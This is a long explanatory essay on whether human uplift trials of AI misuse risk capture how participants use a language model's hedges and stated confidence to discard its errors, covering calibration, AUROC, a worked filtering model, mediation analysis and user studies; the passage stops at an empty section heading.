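# Whether human uplift trials measure how participants use an AI model's confidence to discard its errors

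## What an uplift trial measures, and what it means to discard a model's errors

A human uplift trial measures how much access to an AI model changes people's performance at a task. The models are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. One group works with the model, another works with ordinary resources such as internet search, and the researchers compare their results. "Uplift" is the gain from having the model. AI safety researchers usually run these trials because they worry about misuse, specifically that a chatbot would let people do dangerous work, above all in biology, that they could not otherwise do. They test participants on safer tasks that require similar skills.

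When a model gets something wrong, the wording of its answer sometimes shows it. A chatbot may write "I'm not certain about this", and a participant who notices can discard the answer and look elsewhere. Participants who do this well could get a lot of help from a model that is often wrong, so readers of a trial's result have reason to ask whether participants did this and whether the researchers recorded it.

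### Two groups and a lottery

*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a small trial that uses the simplest form of the design. The researchers randomly assigned 68 medical students to two groups, or arms, of 34. Both arms diagnosed the same cases, one with a language model and one without. Students with the model picked the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. The difference of about 45 percentage points is the total effect, which is the difference in average outcome between the two arms, whatever caused it.

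The difference between the arms measures the effect of access to the model only because the students were assigned by lottery. If they had chosen for themselves, the keen and computer-literate might have picked the model, and their lead would partly reflect those traits. Random assignment spreads knowledge, motivation and experience roughly evenly over the arms, more evenly as the arms get larger, so access to the model is the only systematic difference left. Analysts normally keep everyone in their assigned arm, including people who hardly used the chatbot. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards, calls the result the intent-to-treat effect, meaning the effect of offering people the model. The guidelines avoid the word "uplift" because it presupposes an improvement, though a trial can also find no difference or a loss.

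The size and variety of these trials are hard to judge from outside because some are never published. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run such trials and discussed 16 studies. Fifteen were randomised trials with at least two arms. The smallest had fewer than 20 participants and the largest nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Biology was the most common subject, with six studies, and seven of the 16 concerned worst-case misuse in some way. Students, professionals and specialists stand in for actual malicious actors, who do not volunteer for experiments. The comparison table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) shows that published trials cover both novices and experts (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The tasks in these trials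 range from answering questions at a computer to laboratory bench work.

In safety trials the comparison arm usually has basic internet access, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risk. The total effect is then a gain over searching the web. That baseline is getting harder to keep constant, because search engines now mix AI-written text into their results and little stops participants in the internet arm from consulting a chatbot at home. Either would make the two arms more alike. There is also no placebo chatbot, so participants know they have the model, and their expectations of it can affect how they work.

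### Why researchers do not simply test the model

Uplift trials involve people because the safety question is about what a person manages to do with a model. A benchmark measures the model alone, using a program to score its answers to a fixed set of questions. Benchmarks are far cheaper because researchers can rerun them on every new release, while a trial needs fresh participants each time.

A model's accuracy on its own can be much higher than the accuracy of people using it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK everyday medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Three groups each used a different chatbot, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases.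 People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group.

Part of the loss came from users' opening messages, which left out information the model needed in 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Users also left relevant conditions out of their final answers after discussing them with the model. A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, but only about half as often in the final answers. The chatbots were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all well behind the models of late 2026, so I don't expect the gap to be the same size today.

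A person who uses a model can also, in principle, outscore the model working alone by catching its mistakes.

### What a user can see of a model's doubt

Researchers with the right access can often read the probability that a model internally assigns to an answer. Ordinary users in a chat window normally have only the model's language to go by, as Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*.

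That still leaves several confidence signals, meaning anything in the output that indicates how likely an answer is to be right. The most common is the hedge, wording such as "this may vary". A user can also ask for a number and get "about 80%". The model may decline to answer because it lacks the information, whereas a refusal because the request looks dangerous doesn't indicate what the model knows. A user can also ask the same question again in a new chat and see whether the answer changes. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) want a model's hedges to match how much its answers vary, so that "I am uncertain" means the model would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again. They say current models are poor at this.

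### Calibrated, and no help

Whether any of these signals is useful depends on two easily confused properties. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. Separation (mostly called discrimination in the technical literature) is how well the signal can be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Two hypothetical models each answer 100 questions and get 75 right. One, the flat model, assigns 75% confidence to every answer. The other, the graded model, assigns 90% to half of its answers and 60% to the other half.

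| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 75% | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| Graded | 90% | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Graded | 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated. The flat model is right on 75% of the answers it gives at 75% confidence, and the graded model is right on 90% of one group and 60% of the other, matching its stated confidence. But a user of the flat model can't tell which 25 answers to drop, while a user of the graded model knows that 20 of the 25 errors are among the answers given at 60%, along with 30 right answers. Yona and colleagues make the same point with a model that always reports 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. They extend it to words, arguing that a model that hedges every answer gives its users no signal about which ones are more likely to be wrong.

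The usual measure of separation is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The graded model has 75 × 25 = 1,875 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 900 of them (45 × 20), the two tie in 825, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 150. Counting each tie as half gives 1,312.5 out of 1,875, or 0.70. For the flat model, every pair is a tie, so the score is 0.5.

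The graded model is close to real ones. In the literature that Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUROC values on realistic factual questions mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85, though several came from models that are now old. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its errors to 5% by discarding low-confidence answers meant also discarding 52% of the correct ones.

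How well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones also depends on how one asks for it. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on mathematics problems. When the model was asked before solving them, separation was exactly at chance, 0.500. When it was asked afterwards, separation rose to 0.791.

A more accurate model does not necessarily have better confidence signals. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested fifteen models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, at 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The Brier score combines calibration and separation, so we cannot tell from it which of the two made the difference. Five of the fifteen models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at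 random among four options and always stating 25% confidence.

### Dropping an answer, and the reason for dropping it

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells two people that a museum is open on Mondays, "though hours may vary". The first person discards the answer because of the hedge and goes on Tuesday. The second ignores the hedge but discards the answer because they remember finding the museum closed on a Monday last year, and also goes on Tuesday.

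The first person uses confidence-based filtering, which means dropping or rechecking an answer because of a confidence signal. The second uses content checking, which relies on one's own knowledge or an outside source. Without the words "though hours may vary", the second person would still go on Tuesday, but the first would go on Monday and find the museum closed.

Real cases are often mixed. Someone might see the hedge, open the museum's website and find the right hours there. This also counts as filtering because the hedge prompted the visit, even though the website corrected the error. A person's fallback is what they do after dropping an answer (search, reason it out, ask again or guess), and it can lead to a better or worse answer than the one they dropped.

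Bean and colleagues observed both habits. Two participants seem to have relied on how human the chatbot appeared, and one of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another apparently held back some of the facts and used them later to test the model's suggestions. The overall figures do not separate these two kinds of participant. Of the conditions the chatbots mentioned, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of those participants finally listed. This small difference could reflect attention to the models' tone, medical common sense, or both.

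Filtering can also fail through overreliance, which is accepting a model's wrong answers, or underreliance, which is rejecting its right ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes the aim in earlier research as appropriate reliance, accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. If a model hedges every answer and a person distrusts every hedged answer, the person avoids overreliance but gets no use from the model.

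### Three questions in one

Asking whether uplift trials "measure" filtering means asking at least three questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

Suppose participants with the model discarded a third of its wrong answers because of its hedges. Someone who believes the trial somehow left the benefit of this filtering out of the total effect will want to raise the reported uplift to allow for it. But if the difference between the arms already includes that benefit, the correction counts it twice.

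To measure filtering separately, researchers would need to know which of the model's answers participants dropped, and why. That information may be in the logs of what people and models wrote to each other, which several practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues stressed are unusually rich in these studies. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that the goal of an uplift study should be to describe how people's behaviour changes, ahead of any statistical test of whether uplift occurred. The guidelines for AI trials warn of the opposite case, in which participants develop their own ways of handling the model and the published report doesn't mention them.

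A trial's result may not carry over to a model that signals doubt differently. Paskov and colleagues stress that a trial estimates the effect of one model on one population doing one task at one time. Developers replace their models faster than anyone can recruit new participants, and a replacement may be just as accurate but hedge far more, or hardly at all. The flat model and the graded model above both score 75 out of 100 on a benchmark that counts only right answers, but a trial of one doesn't show how people would do with the other.

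## How discarding errors changes a trial's result

Whether dropping a doubtful answer helps depends on what the participant would use instead. The same hedges can therefore raise one group's score in a trial and lower another's. A small model of filtering, invented here for illustration, shows by how much, using numbers that do not come from any trial.

### One hundred answers

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It hedges on 28 of its 40 wrong answers, but also on 12 of its 60 right ones.

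| | Hedged | Not hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 12 | 48 |
| Wrong | 28 | 12 |

These are fairly good hedges. Their AUROC is 0.75, slightly better than the graded model's.

A participant who ignores the hedges accepts every answer and scores 60. A participant who heeds every hedge keeps the 60 unhedged answers, of which 48 are right, and uses their fallback on the other 40. If the fallback is a search that succeeds 10% of the time, it adds 4 right answers, for a total of 52. If it succeeds 80% of the time, it adds 32, for a total of 80.

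To write this generally, let *a* be the model's accuracy, *h* the share of its wrong answers that carry a hedge, and *f* the share of its right answers that carry one. Let *u* be the chance that the participant heeds a hedge by dropping the answer, and *r* the chance that the fallback then gives a right answer. The participant's accuracy with the model is

A = a(1 − uf) + ur[af + (1 − a)h]

The first term is the share of answers that are right and that the participant keeps. The participant drops a right answer only when the model hedged on it and they heeded the hedge, which happens for a share *uf* of the right answers. The square bracket is the share of all answers, right or wrong, that the model hedged on. Multiplying it by *u* gives the share that the participant drops, and multiplying again by *r* gives the share they replace with a right answer. Here *a* is 0.6, *h* is 0.7 and *f*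 is 0.2.

| Success rate of the fallback (*r*) | Accuracy if no one heeds hedges (*u* = 0) | Accuracy if everyone does (*u* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

### The break-even fallback

Filtering makes no difference when the right answers it throws away equal the right answers the fallback brings in. That means uaf = ur[af + (1 − a)h]. The *u* cancels, which leaves

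r = af / [af + (1 − a)h]

With these numbers the break-even is 0.12 / 0.40, or 0.3, which is the accuracy of the hedged answers, since 12 of the 40 are right. Dropping hedged answers therefore helps people whose own fallback is right more than 30% of the time and hurts those whose fallback is right less often. Because *u* cancels, the break-even is the same for someone who heeds every hedge and someone who heeds one in ten, though the second person gains or loses less.

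Computer scientists call this Chow's rule. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of programs that can decline to answer, traces it to a 1970 paper. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states that a program should decline when its best answer's chance of being right is at or below one minus the penalty for declining, where the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. For a person with a fallback, the penalty for dropping an answer is the chance that the fallback fails, 1 − *r*. One minus that penalty is *r*, so the two rules agree.

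Discarding the answers a model hedges can therefore hurt a novice and help an expert. A novice who can't follow the technical literature might find the right answer 10% of the time without the model. The model's hedged answers are right 30% of the time, so discarding them lowers the novice's accuracy by 8 points. An expert who can work out the answer 80% of the time gains 20 points by discarding them. Telling everyone to distrust hedged answers would be bad advice for novices, who are mostly the people of concern in misuse trials.

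In the model, the fallback works equally well whether or not the chatbot was right. This probably overstates the benefit of filtering, because questions that are hard for a chatbot are often hard to look up as well. The benefit depends on how well the fallback does on the hedged questions. Someone who finds the answer to half of all questions by searching, but to only a quarter of the ones the chatbot hedged on, would score 58 by discarding the hedged answers and 60 by keeping them.

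### Why the total effect does not show whether people filtered

In a hypothetical trial, all participants can fall back on the same internet search that the comparison arm uses. The search works 30% of the time, so the comparison arm scores 30%. The arm with the model scores 60% whether everyone heeds the model's hedges or no one does. The total effect is 30 points in both cases, so it doesn't show whether participants paid attention to the hedges.

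This doesn't require every participant to be exactly at the break-even point. Suppose half have a fallback that works 10% of the time, the other half have one that works 50% of the time, and everyone uses their fallback whenever the model hedges. The first half then scores 52% and the second 68%. The average is again 60%, the same as if no one had filtered, because filtering lowered the first half's expected score by 8 points and raised the second half's by 8.

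Away from the break-even point, filtering changes the average, but different behaviours can produce the same average, so the average alone can't identify which one occurred. An accuracy of 68% could come from people who heed every hedge and have a fallback that works half the time, or from people who heed half the hedges and have a fallback that works 70% of the time. It could also come from people who ignore the hedges but use their own knowledge to correct 8 of the 40 wrong answers, which is content checking.

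The same problem arises in research on people who take advice from AI systems. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) criticize researchers for often conflating how people rely on AI with how good their decisions are. They study yes-or-no decisions, where rejecting a wrong recommendation automatically gives the right answer. They calculate that if the AI is right 70% of the time, people can reach a final accuracy of 70% while following anywhere from 40% to 100% of its recommendations. Someone who follows only 4 out of 10 can still get 7 right by rejecting all 3 wrong recommendations and 3 of the right ones.

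They also compare two hypothetical ways of explaining an AI's advice to its users, both of which raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. The first makes users more selective, so that they follow 30% of the recommendations instead of 50%. The second makes them follow 90%, and the recommendations they still reject are all correct. An experimenter who recorded only accuracy would conclude that the two explanations work equally well.

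A trial also needs to record which answers people drop, not just how often they drop them. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two thirds of the time and people who follow it two thirds of the time. Their accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they reject. Dropping a wrong answer usually helps less in uplift tasks than in yes-or-no decisions, because a person who drops a wrong answer to an open question still has to find the right one.

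Even when participants clearly do worse than the standalone model, meaning the model tested without a human, the reason is hard to identify. In the illustrative model, people who accept every answer do exactly as well as the standalone model. But in the trial of novices that Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, standalone models often did better than novices using them. Novices would produce such a gap if they discarded hedged answers without having better ones, or if they asked poor questions. In the abstract, Zhang attributes the gap to users not getting the best out of the models. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes separating the loss from following an AI too often or too rarely from the loss from failing to tell different situations apart, and measures both against a rational decision-maker facing the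 same task. This requires data on what people did with each recommendation as well as their scores.

### Ten steps in a row

Many of the tasks that worry safety researchers have several steps, and one mistake can ruin the whole attempt. Small differences in accuracy at each step then become large differences in the final result.

In the illustrative model, 48 of the 60 answers without a hedge are right, or 80%. If a user asks again whenever the chatbot hedges and accepts the first answer without a hedge, and each attempt is independent, the user has an 80% chance of being right at each step. Getting through ten steps takes about 17 questions on average, and the chance that all ten are right is 0.8^10, or about 10.7%. A user who always accepts the first answer has a 60% chance of being right at each step and about a 0.6% chance of getting all ten right. Filtering therefore makes complete success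 roughly 18 times as likely, and it requires no knowledge of the subject.

That is the optimistic case, because a chatbot that gets a question wrong once will usually get it wrong again. At the opposite extreme, it gives the same answer with the same hedge however often the user asks. A user with no other fallback eventually has to accept that answer, which returns their chance of getting all ten steps right to 0.6%. A user who replaces hedged answers with a less accurate fallback does even worse. The novice whose fallback is right 10% of the time has a 52% chance of getting each step right by heeding the hedges, so their chance of getting all ten right falls to about 0.14%.

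Real trials do use all-or-nothing outcomes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) used as its main outcome whether novices completed a whole sequence of laboratory tasks. Access to language models did not improve completion, but few people in either arm completed the sequence, which limited what the result could show. The illustration has the same problem. In an arm of 100 people, most likely no one will finish, whether each person's chance of success is 0.6% or 0.14%. The harder the full task, the less an all-or-nothing outcome shows about what participants did along the way, including how they handled the model's errors.

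### Whether a risk assessor needs to know

Someone deciding whether to release a model might reply that it is dangerous if novices who use it do much better than novices who don't, whether the users read its hedges carefully or believed everything it said.

Decision rules for uplift are often built this way. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, written largely by researchers at Amazon, bases its verdict of "material uplift" on the gain over public tools, and its findings informed decisions about safeguards and deployment. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose dividing people's performance with the model by their performance without it, and want regulators to require a review when this ratio passes a set value. They give 5 as an example of the smallest ratio that might matter for safety. Novices in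 the illustrative model who score 10% on their own have a ratio of 6 if they ignore hedges and 5.2 if they heed them. Both ratios are above 5, so the assessor makes the same decision in either case.

For the model, users and task in the trial, the reply is right, since the total effect already includes whatever filtering took place.

Assessors usually apply a trial's result beyond the trial's own conditions, though. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, report that uplift studies increasingly inform decisions about AI, and by the time of a decision the model may be newer or its users more practised. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks for more evidence before extending a result in this way. Part of that evidence is how people respond to a model's low confidence.

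One reason is that how a model hedges can change from one release to the next. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that current training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, as an exam does when a blank answer earns nothing. They want to change how widely used benchmarks score uncertain answers, which could change how developers train models to express doubt.

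In the trial described earlier, the fallback works 30% of the time and the arm with the model scores 60%. Suppose the next model is also right 60% of the time but hedges on 90% of its wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones. Participants who heed hedges will then score about 67%. If the next model instead hedges on half of its right answers and still on 70% of its wrong ones, they will score about 47%. Participants who ignore hedges will score 60% with either model. The first trial would have given 60% whether participants heeded hedges or ignored them, so its result can't be used to choose between these forecasts.

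The same gap affects a proposal by Vaccaro and colleagues to run fewer trials. They suggest using existing trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then predicting each new model's uplift from its scores. Researchers would run new trials only as spot checks or when the prediction crosses a threshold. But all three chatbots above would get the same score on a benchmark that counts only right answers, so their predicted uplift would also be the same. A benchmark that also measured the quality of hedges would help if researchers knew how users respond to them. Vaccaro and colleagues also call for research into how people's ways of working with AI turn its capabilities into better performance.

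People also learn to use a model's hedges. An expert with an 80% fallback who ignores hedges at first but later heeds them all would improve from 60% to 80%, with no change in the model. A trial with newcomers would miss this improvement, but one with people who had used the same chatbot for months might capture it.

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) watched people learn when to trust an AI, then changed the AI. They hired workers online to sort objects as defective or not, with recommendations from a simulated assistant that was right 80% of the time. Accepting a right recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Workers could instead have the object sorted perfectly, for no gain or loss. Always accepting earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 = 0.2 × 16), as did never accepting. Workers could make money only by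 learning which objects the assistant got wrong, such as blue squares.

Halfway through 150 rounds, the researchers replaced the assistant with one that was right 85% of the time. When the new assistant made mistakes where the old one had been reliable, workers did worse than with no update, because they had to relearn when to trust it. When the update introduced no new kinds of mistake, they did better. The cue in this game was the object's appearance, and the assistant never expressed doubt, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about hedges. It does show that people can perform worse after an upgrade that makes the AI more accurate, which matters to an assessor relying on last year's trial.

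A more practical reason to look beyond the total effect is that a trial may not establish it firmly, which leaves an assessor who wanted only that effect with little to go on. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that laboratory studies will most likely be too small to have real statistical power.

### Separating out the part due to filtering

Statisticians call an intermediate behaviour through which a treatment has an effect a mediator. *Testing identification in mediation and dynamic treatment models* (2024) explains that the indirect effect is the part of a treatment's effect that passes through the mediator, and the direct effect is the rest. In an uplift trial, the treatment is access to the model, and filtering is a mediator. The direct effect is the effect access would have if people ignored confidence signals, including any benefit from content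 checking. The indirect effect is what filtering then adds or takes away.

Experts with an 80% fallback show why one might want to separate the direct and indirect effects. Suppose again that the comparison arm does as well as the fallback, so it scores 80%. Experts who accepted everything from the chatbot would score 60%, a direct effect of minus 20 points. Filtering raises their score to 80%, an indirect effect of plus 20 points. The total effect is zero, even though the model would lower experts' scores by 20 points if they ignored its hedges. A reader who saw only the total might reasonably conclude that the model makes no difference to experts.

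The indirect effect is much harder to estimate than the total effect. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) shows that, without further assumptions, checking for a mechanism by testing whether the treatment changes the mediator reveals relatively little about the indirect effect. This test is especially uninformative in uplift trials. People in the internet arm have no model answers to drop, so the arm with the model will show more filtering if even one participant drops an answer. And if the fallback works 30% of the time, participants could drop 40% of all answers with no effect on the average, provided the dropped answers would also have worked 30% of the time.

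To go further, researchers usually assume sequential ignorability, which has two parts. First, access to the model is unrelated to how well people would have done anyway, once researchers account for what they measured beforehand. Second, among people with the same access and the same measured characteristics, filtering is also unrelated to how well they would have done. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Mediation Effects with Bayesian Decision Tree Ensembles* (2023) notes that random assignment guarantees the first part but not the second. Even when access is randomly assigned, participants decide for themselves whether to heed the model's expressions of uncertainty.

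Suppose half the participants are skilled searchers whose fallback works 50% of the time, and the other half are poor searchers whose fallback works 10% of the time. The skilled searchers filter by heeding every hedge and score 68%. The poor searchers ignore hedges and score 60%. The skilled searchers would also score 60% if they ignored hedges, so filtering raises their score by 8 points. It would lower the poor searchers' score by 8 points, to 52%, so its average effect across all participants is zero. Comparing people who filter with people who don't would still show an 8-point difference, which would overstate the average benefit of filtering.

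Measuring everyone's search skill before the trial would fix this example, but an unmeasured trait such as patience could cause the same problem. Researchers also can't solve the problem by adjusting for things that access itself has changed. The version of the assumption in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010) has to hold without such adjustments. For example, participants might learn some biology from the chatbot as they work, which would make them better both at judging its doubtful answers and at the task itself. It would then be a mistake to adjust for their knowledge at the end of the trial.

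*Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) notes that even randomisation cannot enforce the part of the assumption about the mediator, and calls for a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how far the estimate would move if the assumption were wrong by a given amount. Researchers can also run a different experiment, in which they randomly choose which participants see the model's hedges. That would measure the effect of showing the hedges, though each participant would still choose whether to act on them.

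## Hedges and stated confidence: whether they mark errors and whether people act on them

Several research groups have tested how people respond when an AI system expresses doubt, but they used puzzles, trivia and exam questions rather than the biology tasks of uplift trials. People usually notice the doubt and trust the answer less, but their own final answers improve much less reliably. Models state most of their errors without hedging, and people who reject an answer often don't have a better one.

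### How often a wrong answer carries a hedge

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) counted the hedges that five models produced without being asked to. All five are open-weight models, which anyone can download, including Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The researchers asked each model 142 factual questions, 28 of them about clinical knowledge, once in full and once with a key detail missing. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became one about which tribe "this chief" led.

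The models hedged on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The AUROC was 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing and far below the 0.75 of the illustrative chatbot in the previous section.

The published percentages imply that about 17 of every 100 answers were hedged and that 36% of those were right. Someone who replaced every hedged answer with a fallback that works 80% of the time would therefore raise their accuracy from about 56% to 63%, compared with a rise from 60% to 80% in the illustration. With a fallback that works 10% of the time, their accuracy would fall to about 51%. Even a perfect fallback would raise it to only 67%, because three quarters of the errors were not hedged.

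Leaving a detail out of a question made the models less accurate but hardly changed how often they hedged their wrong answers. They asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. Their error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. They hedged on 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. This is a problem for novices, who may leave out needed details, as Bean and colleagues' participants often did.

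The models may hedge more in ordinary use. Sadi and colleagues told them to answer "accurately and concisely" and chose the lowest reasoning settings, which may have discouraged hedging. The best commercial models are also stronger than these five. But hedges are hard to recognise. When two of the researchers classified the wording of the same answers, they at first agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.498, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They agreed completely after rereading their definitions and scoring again, but trial participants have no such definitions.

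Models may sound so sure partly because of their training. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that the people who rate answers during training prefer long, detailed explanations, which pushes models towards convincing ones. They also suggest that once a model has written an answer, it continues with whatever text fits that answer best, so the explanation comes out assertive. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) makes a related claim in its title about the confidence models report.

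### Numbers, and what a chat window shows

A model's internal probabilities can separate right answers from wrong ones better than its wording does. On exam and trivia questions, Steyvers and colleagues found that these probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.75 for PaLM 2 and 0.78 for a small version of GPT-4o. These models are old. The researchers chose questions to cover all levels of confidence fairly evenly, so a more typical set could give different figures.

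Asking a model for its confidence can fix its calibration without making its confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Poelitz and colleagues studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece, and an AI model that sees only the available pieces has to pick the right one. GPT-4.1 picked correctly 53% of the time, but its internal probabilities averaged 97%. When the researchers asked it separately how likely each piece was, its confidence in the piece it had picked averaged 55%, nearly matching its accuracy. But the stated numbers separated right picks from wrong ones about as well as the internal ones did, with AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.64. On a harder subset of moves, where the model was right only 36% of the time, the stated numbers did no better than chance.

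Other models report high confidence every time. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence in their explanations averaged 94%, regardless of how good the explanations were.

Instead of numbers, ordinary chat windows often show a warning that AI can make mistakes. Like the flat model's constant 75%, the warning is the same for every answer, so it doesn't help users choose which answers to drop. More detailed warnings may not help much either. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people read structured information about the risks of using language models for health questions. The information lowered their trust in the models but did not make them feel more confident about deciding when to rely on them. People who knew less about AI tended to lose more trust, but they didn't feel any surer about when to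 use it either.

### What readers make of a hedge

A hedge can lower a person's trust in an answer without changing whether they use it. It can also change whether they use the answer without making them more accurate. Experiments that measure only one of these outcomes can therefore have compatible results that seem to conflict.

Stated confidence strongly affects whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports an experiment in which people relied on answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time, and "I am certain it's" 96% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues note that the experiment used a simulated trivia task without real model outputs. It shows that people understand the phrases, but not that heeding a real model's phrases would help them.

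Steyvers and colleagues tested 301 people online with real model outputs. Each person saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. In the first experiment, the models wrote explanations in their default style. Readers' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, far below the 0.75 to 0.78 of the models' internal probabilities. Readers therefore missed most of the information in those probabilities about which answers to doubt.

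In the second experiment, the researchers told the models to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, and varied the length of the explanations. Readers trusted the answers less when the wording was less certain. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then kept only the ratings of answers whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these ratings, readers told right answers from wrong ones better than readers of the default explanations had.

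Poelitz and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, in which people had less confidence in answers with first-person hedges than in confidently worded ones, and accepted them less often. Poelitz and colleagues write that accuracy did not improve, but the original paper's abstract reports that it did, so the experiment is safer to cite on reliance than on accuracy.

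### Dropping the wrong answers, or dropping everything

To tell successful filtering from general suspicion, researchers have to report how often people accept right answers as well as wrong ones.

Poelitz and colleagues had 210 people judge recorded moves from the puzzle. For each move, participants chose to accept it, undo it, ask the AI to explain, or give a more specific instruction. Each person saw one of five versions of the same moves.

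| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 points |
| The message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 points |
| The message, the description, and hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 points |
| The message, the description, and hedges where the model was unsure | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 points |
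| The original message and the AI's board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 points |

With only the original message, participants accepted right and wrong moves at almost the same rate. With the description, they knew which piece the instruction meant, so they could check the content and notice a mismatch. That alone reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points. Adding hedges to wrong moves reduced it by another 21 points, while acceptance of right moves fell by only 5. This confidence-based filtering, on top of content checking, worked about as well as letting participants see the board.

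But these hedges were more accurate than any real model could place, because the researchers used the correct answers to put them on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. When they placed the same hedges according to GPT-4.1's own uncertainty, 29 fell on wrong moves and 13 on right ones. So 31% of the hedged moves were right, compared with about 36% of all moves, and a hedge gave almost no indication of whether a move was right.

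Participants acted on these hedges anyway. Acceptance fell from 87% to 49% on the 13 right moves and from 57% to 41% on the 29 wrong moves. Compared with the description alone, the model's own hedges lowered acceptance of right moves by about 18 points and of wrong moves by about 7. Neither difference was statistically significant, with around 42 people in each group, but the result is consistent with the previous section's arithmetic, in which acting on bad hedges does more harm than ignoring them.

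Displayed probabilities may have a similar effect. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, chosen so that ChatGPT-5 got six right and four wrong. Participants who saw only ChatGPT-5's answers agreed with 62.5% of the right ones and replaced 27.5% of the wrong ones with the correct answer. For participants who also saw its probabilities, these figures were 55.0% and 35.0%. They corrected more errors but rejected more right answers, so their final accuracy was about the same (47.0%, compared with 48.5% without probabilities). Each group had only 20 people, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

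Displaying uncertainty doesn't always make people more suspicious. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared a baseline with three displays, which marked uncertainty for individual tokens (words or parts of words), for relations, or for the whole output. People's confidence in the model's responses did not differ significantly between the four conditions. The token display led people to agree with the AI more often.

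### When people have nothing better to use

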